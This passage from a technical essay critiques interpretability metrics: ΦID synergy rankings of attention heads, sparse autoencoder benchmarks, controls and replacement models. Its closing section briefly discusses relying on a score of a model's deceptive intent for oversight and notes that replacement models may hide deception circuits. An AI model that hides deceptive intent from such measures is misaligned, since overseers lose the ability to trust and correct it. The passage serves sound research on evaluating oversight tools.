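Persistent redundancy is the top left entry, 0. Persistent synergy is the information that requires both lamps at both moments. To calculate it, we take the last entry in each row, subtract the entries for A and B, and add back the entry for "A or B", which was subtracted twice. The four rows give 1, 0, 0 and 1. Combining these four numbers in the same way gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits.

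So two lamps that have nothing to do with each other have 2 bits of persistent synergy, which is all the information there is. (Four of the other 14 parts are −1 bit, so this version of ΦID also breaks the rule against negative parts.) The same calculation for other pairs of lamps gives:

| Pair of lamps | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and never change | 2 | 0 |
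| Copy each other's last state | 2 | 0 |
| Change at random, but matching lamps stay matched and others stay unmatched | 1 | 0 |
| Always in the same state, and never change | 0 | 1 |
| Independent new coin tosses every second | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same score, although the first is unconnected and the second has a Φ of 2 bits in version 2.0 of integrated information theory. The third pair is the clearest case of synergy, because the only lasting information is whether the lamps match, which nobody can learn from one lamp. Yet it scores half as much as the unconnected pair.

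The result is similar for continuous activity. Suppose each of two components correlates at 0.8 with its own next value, and neither influences the other. If they are unrelated, persistent synergy is 1.02 nats and persistent redundancy is 0. If they correlate at 0.9 because the same noise affects both, synergy is 0.66 nats and redundancy is 0.37. Two components can therefore score high on synergy just because each is predictable from its own past and they behave differently from each other.

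### From a language model to a ranking of its heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious use of ΦID on language models so far. They argue that the models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, similar to one previously reported in the human brain. They took their method from that brain research, and several of its steps change what the final number means.

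The researchers first gave each model 60 short prompts, such as correcting a sentence or inventing a sport for Mars, and let it write 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in response to each. For each token, every attention head produces a vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers recorded only its magnitude, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. This makes the calculation manageable, but it discards the vector's direction, which carries most of the content. A head could produce completely different information for two tokens and have the same recorded activity. The researchers acknowledge this simplification.

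The analysis treated each generated token as one time step. A brain has its own time scale, whereas a language model computes both from token to token and from layer to layer within each token. A head in layer 5 can directly affect one in layer 20 within the same step, but ΦID treats their activity as simultaneous and counts only the information that carries over from one token to the next.

They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads, so the analysis would miss a synergy among three heads that no pair shows. They name I_min as their redundancy function but do not state which double-redundancy function or estimator they used. The results depend on these choices and are also subject to the estimation errors discussed in the previous section.

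Finally, they averaged each head's persistent synergy and persistent redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other. A head can therefore score high because its synergy is high or because its redundancy is low. The score is purely relative, so some heads will be at the top even in a model with almost no synergy.

### The evidence for a synergistic core

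In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers ranked higher on average than those in early and late layers. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts (subnetworks that the model activates selectively) instead of heads.

To find out whether the pattern comes from training or from the architecture, they examined versions of Pythia-1B saved at many stages of training. The earliest versions did not have the pattern, and it emerged gradually. This is good evidence that architecture alone does not produce it. But training changes almost everything about how heads behave, including how steady their activity is and how closely it follows that of other heads, so the result doesn't show that the pattern is synergy.

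The researchers also switched off heads in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching off heads in random order did. In another experiment, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise went into the most synergistic heads and least when it went into the most redundant ones.

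Their last experiment tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They trained half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and left the others unchanged. The trained half was the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random selection, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs), was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

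The g of 5.0 is very large partly because the runs were similar to each other, so it does not by itself mean a large gain in accuracy. The comparison with random heads is much less certain. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 2.8. The researchers also reported each reinforcement learning run's highest score on the benchmark across six checkpoints, which favours any group whose accuracy fluctuates more.

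Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the training methods by arguing that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, whereas supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network. This is possible, but a significant difference under one method and none under the other is not evidence that the methods differ. Testing that would require comparing the two differences directly.

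### Importance or synergy?

The interventions are evidence that the ranking predicts which heads matter. They don't establish that it measures synergy, because a head can matter for many other reasons. The ranking is useful even if "synergy" is the wrong name for it, just as PCI is useful although nobody knows whether it tracks Φ.

Depth is one such reason. The highest-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, so adding noise to them mostly disrupts those layers. The researchers do not describe matching their random heads by layer. A matched control would choose heads at random but take as many from each layer as the synergistic group does. If adding noise to the synergistic heads still had a larger effect, depth could not explain the difference.

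It is hard to predict how that would turn out, because earlier studies conflict. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several in which removing middle layers did little harm, which suggests that depth alone would not produce their result, but also others that found the middle layers especially important. They suggest that the studies showing little harm used tasks too simple to need much integration, but their experiments did not test this explanation directly.

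Another possible reason is that high-ranked heads do something that other heads do not. A model can lose one of several heads that do the same job without much effect, but it may have no substitute for a head whose activity is unlike that of the others. As the lamp example shows, the MMI version of ΦID gives high synergy and low redundancy to components that are steady and unrelated to each other. A ranking based on it could therefore predict importance without detecting any integration.

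The fourth pair of lamps illustrates the low end of the ranking. The two lamps are always in the same state, so losing one loses no information. This fits well with the finding that noise in redundant heads does the least harm. That finding is better evidence that the ranking detects redundancy than that it detects synergy.

The study names only one redundancy function, and trying another would help to distinguish these explanations. A function that gives zero in the copy example should classify the information in two steady, unrelated heads as unique. If the middle layers still ranked highest with this function, the case for synergy would be much stronger. It would also help to compare the ranking with a much simpler one, such as ranking heads by how weakly their activity correlates with that of other heads. If the simpler ranking predicted the damage equally well, ΦID would have added nothing.

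### A second study with the same measure

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern two months later. They used the same vector lengths, the same time step and the same two parts of ΦID, which they call "composition" and "preservation" instead of synergy and redundancy. They recorded models answering ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used an estimator that assumes normally distributed data. Composition was again highest in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed heads in order from the highest composition score, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the heads with the highest preservation scores.

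The finding carried over to different prompts and another way of combining the scores, which makes it more likely that the ranking predicts importance. But the study used MMI throughout, so it could not show whether the pattern depends on that choice. "Composition" is also a questionable term for a score that gives 2 bits to two lamps that never interact.

They also applied the measure to the other main component of each layer, a small network called an MLP that processes each token's activations separately. With the MLPs alone, composition increased gradually towards the later intermediate layers, without a sharp peak in the middle. The peak became sharper when they combined the MLPs with attention. So the location of the "core" depends partly on which components one measures.

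The study's best evidence about the middle layers comes from a classifier rather than from ΦID. The researchers wrote sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained the classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the activations, then tested it on the other set. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the particular word was also harder to identify. This suggests that these layers represent abstract patterns more than the outer layers do.

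The composition score and abstraction peak at about the same depth, but this does not confirm that the score measures abstraction. Many properties of a network rise and then fall from its first layer to its last, and any two of them will agree in this way. A better test would compare heads within a layer to see whether those with higher scores contribute more to recognising the pattern.

Another of their experiments makes depth a more plausible explanation for the effects of removing heads. They skipped whole layers, chosen by position rather than by the scores of individual heads, and found that skipping a middle layer tended to disturb later layers most. They left the first and last layers out of the experiment on heads, which removes the most extreme cases, but they do not describe matching the remaining heads by layer.

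### What a random system would score

Even with an agreed definition of redundancy, comparing synergy between two systems, or two layers, can mislead if they differ in total information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with two correlated sources and an outcome that is half their sum plus noise. The sources and their relationship to the outcome stay the same, and only the amount of noise changes. With MMI, the results in nats are:

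| Variance of the noise | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 26% |

More noise turns a system with mostly synergy into one with mostly redundancy. Dividing by the total mutual information does not correct for this, because synergy and redundancy do not grow in proportion to it. When Liardi and colleagues generated thousands of random systems with a total of 1 nat, unique information was usually the largest part, while in random systems with 3 nats, synergy was usually the largest.

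Their solution is to compare each system with random systems that have the same total information. They generate a random system, adjust its noise until its total information matches, calculate its synergy, and repeat this many times. The original system's score is the percentage of random systems with less synergy. In three test systems built to have mainly redundant, unique or synergistic information, the scores were as expected and hardly changed when the noise level did.

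The correction can reverse a conclusion, as it did for synergy in recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Compared with a placebo, all three drugs reduced both synergy and redundancy, because they reduced the total. When measured relative to random systems with the same total, synergy rose but redundancy still fell.

The correction also made different definitions agree better. The researchers calculated each drug's effect on each person with MMI and with a definition called CCS, which gives zero redundancy in the copy example. These are the correlations between the two sets of results:

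| | Divided by total information | Compared with random systems |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy, LSD | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Synergy, ketamine | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Synergy, psilocybin | −0.44 | 0.79 |
| Redundancy, LSD | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Redundancy, ketamine | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Redundancy, psilocybin | −0.15 | 0.76 |

The correlation increased in all six cases, but the increase was statistically significant in only three. With the usual correction, switching from one definition to the other could have reversed the conclusion about psilocybin. Better agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that either definition measures what people mean by synergy, since two measures can agree because they share an error.

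The result also depends on the random system used for comparison. Liardi and colleagues warn that random systems too unlike the real one make poor baselines, and that nobody knows what a realistic baseline for the brain would be. The same problem arises for attention heads. The simplest baseline is shuffled real data, which Goodall and colleagues produced by pairing premises at random. Redundancy was 0.63 bits per token for real pairs and 0.12 for shuffled ones, so most of the redundancy in real pairs came from premises that belonged together.

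Neither study of attention heads reports a baseline of this kind. Middle-layer heads could have higher synergy scores just because their activity is more predictable from one token to the next. Liardi and colleagues developed their correction for partial information decomposition and left its extension to ΦID for future work. A first baseline for attention heads could pair one head's activity with another's recorded on a different prompt. Each head's activity would be as predictable from token to token as before, but the two heads could not interact, so any remaining synergy would not be evidence of integration.

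## Testing interpretability metrics against known answers

Neither study of attention heads included a case with a known amount of synergy, so the researchers could not check that their rankings measured synergy. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models, have started to build cases with known answers. In one of these tests, a standard metric gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 imperfect ones.

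### Sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

The simplest way to study a network is one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is therefore the wrong unit for people trying to understand a network, and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

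z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero, so only a few are active for any input. The encoder, W_enc, determines which latents are active, and the decoder, W_dec, holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one concept, such as French text.

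Anyone can measure the reconstruction error and count the active latents. But these numbers don't show whether the latents match the features that the language model really uses, and nobody has a list of those. Developers therefore rely on proxies, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six:

| Metric | How it works |
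|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as a text's language, from only a few latents |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 and more careful fitting |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier learns professions from data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. The score is how much of the resulting bias disappears when one switches off the latents most associated with gender |
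| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | One switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession. The score is how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions |
| Automated interpretation | One language model describes when a latent is active, and another uses the description to predict its activity on new text |
| RAVEL | One uses latents to change a single fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing other facts |

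Chanin lists five requirements for a good metric:

- It should rise with true quality, where someone knows the true quality.
- It should rise as an autoencoder trains.
- It should give nearly the same score when someone repeats the evaluation with a different random seed.
- It should differ between autoencoders by much more than it fluctuates within one training run.
- It should rank autoencoders the same way under any of its interchangeable settings.

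No single set of autoencoders can test all five, so Chanin ran three tests: scoring one autoencoder repeatedly, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with known answers on artificial data.

### One autoencoder scored five times

For the first test, Chanin took a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and ran each evaluation on it five times with different seeds. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any variation in the score is noise. The table gives this noise as the standard deviation, expressed as a percentage of the average score.

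| Metric | Average score | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 switched off | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 switched off | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column applies to someone who scores two autoencoders once each. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2 times that of one score. Because Chanin estimated the standard deviation of one score from only five runs, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, which gives 3.93 times the standard deviation of one score.

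TPP is even noisier at its default setting, which switches off 10 latents. The noise is 39% of the average score, and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.039, more than the score itself (0.025). But this kind of noise is fairly easy to fix by repeating the evaluation and averaging the results.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four very different autoencoders and scored each at 28 points during training. Reconstruction error fell throughout, but TPP fell in all four when 50 or more latents were switched off and rose in all four when 10 were, so whether training appeared to help depended on a setting that should not matter. SCR also fell with 500 latents switched off, and at its default of 10 it fell for two of the four.

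A second group contained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, and Chanin trained each variant three times. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those seven just measure reconstruction. For nine of the other 27 scores, a different variant ranked first in each of the three rounds of training. A score that ranked the variants at random would produce this result three times in eight.

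The metrics ranked the four very different autoencoders fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of metrics, but the average was 0.08 for the four similar ones. This low agreement is a problem for developers, who mostly compare similar designs. Similarly, the six candidate measures of integrated information ranked very different networks alike but moved in opposite directions when only one property changed.

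The 0.08 could also arise because the four variants are about equally good, which would leave no correct order for the metrics to agree on. And each ranking has only four items, so a single swap changes it a lot.

### A scrambled autoencoder with an unchanged score

A metric can give repeatable scores and distinguish well between autoencoders without measuring their quality. A tape measure, for example, gives repeatable readings and distinguishes between people by height, but it doesn't measure their weight.

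As one control, Chanin took a working autoencoder for Gemma and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction. For example, a latent that was active for French text might now add the direction for cooking. Another control had random weights, adjusted to keep the usual number of latents active.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
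| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretation, because all three use only the encoder. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics, yet it cannot detect that half of the autoencoder is broken. That may not matter to someone who only wants to read concepts from a model, but it matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour through the latents. SCR, which Chanin advises against using, detects the problem easily. (TPP's fall is less convincing, as it is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of its own repeated scores.)

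The random autoencoder provides a null, the score to expect when the property is absent. On sae-probes, the autoencoder with random weights scores 0.745 and the trained one scores 0.881, so the real gain from training is 0.136.

Null comparisons are important outside benchmarks too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number they ran. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

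### 16,384 planted features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k to compare the metrics with true quality. This program generates artificial activations from 16,384 planted features. Each feature is a random direction, and each activation is a sum of the features that are on, at varying strengths. To imitate the structure of language, 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be on only if its parent is on and its siblings are off, just as an animal can be a dog or a cat but not both. The other 5,504 features turn on independently. Most features turn on rarely, though a few are common.

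Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for a quarter of the features, and Chanin assumed that the autoencoders would learn roughly the most common ones. Two scores measured their true quality. The direction score pairs latents with planted features and averages the cosine similarity between them. The activity score, an F1 score, measures how well latents' activity matches that of their features, counting both misses and false alarms. Chanin also built an "oracle" that has the 4,096 most common features as its latents and scores 1 on both measures.

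These are the rank correlations across the 35 trained autoencoders:

| Metric | With the direction score | With the activity score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for mixed combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, 10 switched off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 switched off | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 switched off | 0.65 | 0.41 |
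| SCR, 500 switched off | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Each mixed combination pairs a feature that the autoencoder has room for with one it lacks room for. These combinations imitate concepts such as "the letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L or small l".

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either true score, because the two scores measure different qualities. An autoencoder with many active latents can have the right directions but latents that are active too often, which lowers only its activity score. The rule is lenient, since each metric has two ways to pass. Sparse probing passes, but SCR with 500 latents switched off tracks neither score.

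TPP with 500 latents switched off seems to pass, with a correlation of 0.60, but it is probably responding to something other than how well the autoencoder isolates the features it has learned. Chanin also ran TPP on features that the autoencoders had no room to learn, where a good metric should show no relationship with quality, and the correlation was even higher, at 0.71.

The default version of SCR has a correlation of 0.65 with the direction score, but it scores the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. A metric can therefore rank ordinary cases fairly well and still misrank one that is better than all of them. Developers who optimised their autoencoders for SCR could make them less like the oracle.

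Sparse probing does little to distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for nearly every trained autoencoder, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Whether planted features resemble real ones

The features of a real language model may be nothing like the planted ones. SynthSAEBench assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions. If a model represents some concepts differently, for example as positions around a circle, a metric could work well on planted features and badly on real ones, or the reverse.

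The results depend on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the test on three variations, in which features were on half as often, on one and a half times as often, or varied more in strength. The correlation between default SCR and the direction score ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. For sparse probing on single features, it ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, although Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between sparsity and the direction score in that variation. Each variation had only five trained autoencoders, so chance could account for much of the spread.

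This objection applies much more strongly to a metric's successes than to its failures. SynthSAEBench gives sparse autoencoders nearly ideal conditions, because the activations really are sparse sums of directions. If a metric gives the perfect answer a low score even there, we would need a special reason to expect it to work better on a language model. Comparisons with exact Φ in small networks are likewise better for ruling out measures than for approving them.

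SCR and TPP also behaved badly when Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma, so the case against them doesn't rest only on planted features. Shuffling the decoder didn't require planted features either. Some real networks also have partly known answers. Chanin cites earlier work on networks trained on Othello and chess, where the positions of the pieces give researchers a list of facts that the network probably represents. None of this shows that sparse probing is right for language models, and Chanin says that even the metrics that passed could have flaws that nobody can measure without knowing the true features.

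### A test of direction

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, tried to test metrics on real autoencoders without knowing the true features. They were interested in polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one latent. If the true concepts were known, one could define it as

P = average over latents of (1 − the highest squared cosine similarity with any concept)

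A latent that matches one concept exactly contributes 0, and a latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 1/2.

Suppose that thunder and lightning nearly always appear together in the training text. One latent that adds the two concepts can represent both, while separate latents would both have to be active. An autoencoder trained to use few active latents therefore tends to mix concepts that occur together. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and accuracy, and often makes it worse.

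They turned this into a test for pairs of autoencoders. If the first has no more active latents and no more reconstruction error than the second, and is strictly lower on at least one of the two, it should be at least as polysemantic as the second. A metric violates this prediction if it rates the first as less polysemantic. A perfect metric should never violate the prediction, and a random one should violate it in about 50% of pairs.

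On one family of autoencoders for Gemma, automated interpretation violated it in 89% of pairs, the worst result of the nine metrics tested. Sparse probing did best, at 35%, and TPP was close to 50%. On a second family, every metric but one tended to move in the wrong direction. Automated interpretation also takes by far the most computation, because it needs a language model to write and judge the descriptions.

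Mencattini and colleagues present the test as a necessary condition, one that a good metric must meet but a bad one might meet too. I think even a good metric can violate it, because the theorem is about the best possible autoencoder for each level of sparsity and accuracy, while the test compares actual autoencoders, which may not be the best possible. Suppose there are three concepts and every input contains exactly one of them. An autoencoder with three latents can give each concept its own latent, with one active at a time and no error. An autoencoder with only two latents, one of which is used for two concepts, also has one active at a time, but it has more error and more mixing. A perfect metric would correctly score the second autoencoder as more mixed, and the test would count that score as a violation.

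The test also conflicts with one of Chanin's requirements. When an autoencoder has the same number of active latents late in training as it had early on, but a lower error, Chanin requires its quality score to rise, while Mencattini and colleagues' test requires its polysemanticity not to fall. A metric that treats less mixing as better quality cannot meet both requirements. Neither rule can be relied on in every case. In Mencattini and colleagues' own toy example, an autoencoder starts with nearly pure latents and mixes them as it trains.

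The 89% means that autoencoders with better sparsity and accuracy usually got better automated interpretation scores too. The scores may reflect something other than interpretability, or these autoencoders may really have been easier to interpret. For most metrics, planted features could show which explanation is right, but they can't here because automated interpretation needs real text.

### A positive control that scored below the null

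Researchers can sometimes find a known answer inside the language model itself. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that gave plausible but wrong results in a research programme on how models refuse harmful requests.

One of the programme's questions was whether a model's decision to refuse uses its representation of morality. Researchers can find a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying, and several directions that separate kinds of moral content. The moral directions span a three-dimensional subspace. Researchers then measure how much of the refusal direction lies within that subspace, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A low value would suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's moral concepts.

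Trusting a low value requires a positive control, a case known to have the property. The controls here were moral directions left out when constructing the subspace, which should score high. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at the last position before the model starts its answer. For the null, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. The top 5% of these scored above 0.557, higher than any of the controls.

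Even directions known to be moral scored no higher than random ones often do. A score of 0.3 for the refusal direction would have shown nothing, because the measurement doesn't detect moral content at that position even when it is there.

The cause is that activations at that position vary in very few dimensions. One can estimate the effective number with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the activations' main axes. Four equal variances give 4, and a single dominant one gives about 1. At this position the ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at positions within the request. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions typically has a component of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 within a three-dimensional subspace, which is almost exactly what the positive controls scored. With 1,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.05, and a real moral direction would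 stand out.

However, a low participation ratio is only a warning sign. The ratio was also low at the corresponding position in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the positive control was still higher than the null (0.53 versus 0.48).

The null can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in activations, so random directions drawn to match that variance nearly all point the same way. This gave a null of 0.92, which a real effect could barely exceed. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance usually helps, but it can also erase real differences. In one case, rescaling put the refusal direction above the controls, while removing the dominant dimensions put it below them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that neither repair could fix the measurement in that case.

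A wrong total revealed another failure. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each part of OLMo-3 contributes to the refusal direction, then divided the sum by the amount actually present. The result should have been 1, but it was 3.05. OLMo-3 rescales the output of each block before adding it to the activations, and the calculation had omitted this step. The original check accepted any result above 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Including the rescaling brought the result to 0.9999 and raised the share attributed to the MLPs from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had also affected the comparison between parts.

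The evidence comes from one research programme, and each failure was shown in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the list contains only the failures that someone caught, so it doesn't show how many the checks miss. But a positive control requires only a case where everyone agrees that the property is present, not a theory of the model's true features.

### Disagreement about the right answer

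Knowing everything about a model doesn't always settle the right answer. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines metrics for methods that identify the most important pixels in an image. The metrics alter those pixels and measure how the model's output changes. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Pixel A has value 10 and weight 1, while pixel B has value 1 and weight 5. Setting A to zero changes the output by 10 and setting B to zero changes it by 5, so A seems more important. Adding 0.5 to each instead changes the output by 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so B seems more important. The paper proves that different methods are optimal under these two kinds of change, even for such a simple model.

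Researchers also disagree about what the basic features of language models are. Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too mixed to interpret, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for arbitrary mixing, and that they can study neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

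In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote one of the Gospels. The topics seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

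Neurons may still be hard to use in large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, there could still be far too many for a person to follow.

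This dispute affects tests with planted features, such as SynthSAEBench, which plants features as random directions and scores autoencoders on how well they find them. If a real model's basic units are its neurons, a method that does well on SynthSAEBench may be solving a problem that doesn't arise in that model. Some researchers are also relying less on a complete list of features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from breaking models down completely towards present-day safety uses, where researchers can sometimes judge a method by its results.

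### Replacement models

Some researchers build a replacement model, which swaps parts of a network for sparse features that are easier to interpret. A common version replaces the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. Researchers then trace how the features influence one another and treat the result as an explanation of the original model.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the weak point of this approach the "proxy fidelity problem". A replacement can reproduce a model's activations and outputs but compute them in a different way. It may then contain features and circuits that the original doesn't have, or be missing some that the original has. If researchers search the replacement for a circuit that produces deception and find none, they have shown only that the replacement doesn't seem to have one.

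Two networks can, in principle, produce the same outputs while differing internally, as He and colleagues showed with a pair that differed in integrated information. Addition is a simpler example. Suppose a model computes a + b + c by adding a and b first, while its replacement adds b and c first. Their outputs agree for every input, so comparing outputs cannot reveal the difference.

Barez and colleagues suggest testing replacements with interchange interventions, which copy an intermediate value from one run into another. Suppose both networks run first on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 7. In the original, copying the intermediate sum from the second run (4 + 5 = 9) into the first gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the replacement, copying the intermediate sum from the second run (5 + 7 = 12) into the first gives 1 + 12 = 13. The different results show that the networks work differently inside.

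However, a large model has too many intermediate values to test every swap, and a replacement that passes on a sample may fail on unusual inputs. Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two computations can differ for a given reconstruction error. Such a limit would make a replacement an approximation in Barrett and colleagues' sense, but the addition example shows that the limit could not depend on the outputs alone.

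## What must be shown before a measure is used for oversight

Oversight means using measurements of an AI system to decide whether to trust, restrict, retrain or stop it. Suppose a company has a score for how strongly a model intends to deceive its users, and a new model scores low. If the company releases the model for that reason, it relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Where researchers know how much deceptive intent a model has, the score agrees with it.
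2. The new model resembles those test cases in every respect that the agreement depends on.
3. The company's own use of the score has not broken the agreement.
4. Deceptive intent bears on the harm that the company wants to prevent.

If any of the four premises is false, the low score is no reason to trust the model, however well supported the other three are. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

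Tests in small networks and on planted features mostly concern the first premise. The fourth premise can fail even if the measure is perfect. A model can do serious damage by mistake, so proving that it has no deceptive intent would not show that it is safe. An overseer can avoid this problem by testing the measure directly against the property of concern, as PCI's developers did with consciousness.

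### From small systems to large ones

Results from small networks do not show whether a measure's error grows with network size or how the measure responds to features that only large networks have.

Differences in network size can create some of the agreement between a measure and Φ. In Nilsen and colleagues' networks, average Φ rose from 0.015 with three nodes to 0.386 with six. The number of reachable states, one of the measures that agreed best with peak Φ, also tends to rise with size, because a larger network has more states to reach. Part of the correlation across all the networks could therefore come from telling large networks from small ones. That part would not help someone compare two networks of 100 nodes. Calculating the correlation separately for each size would remove this effect.

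A proof is the best reason to extend a result to larger systems. For example, the complex is the subsystem with the most Φ, so if six nodes in a network of 1,000 have a Φ of 1.9, the complex must have a Φ of at least 1.9.

An error that stays flat as networks grow is weaker evidence because, as Mayeux warned about Φ itself, different growth patterns can look alike over a short range. Suppose each added node multiplies the error by 1.1. The error might rise from 3% of the true value at three nodes to 4% at six, which noisy data could hide. It would be below 6% at ten nodes but more than 300 times the true value at 100.

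Tests at intermediate sizes are more convincing if researchers predict the results. They could develop a measure on networks of up to seven nodes, write down the error they expect at ten nodes, and then calculate exact Φ at that size. Researchers also know something about Φ in some larger networks. A feed-forward chain of 40 units has a Φ of zero, and Mayeux proved that certain rings of 40 units have a very large Φ. A measure that scored the chain above one of these rings would fail at that size, even though nobody can calculate the ring's exact Φ.

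Agreement across different kinds of system also helps, because the result is then less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one kind. Nilsen and colleagues held the noise, the thresholds and the type of node fixed, and they suggest varying these next.

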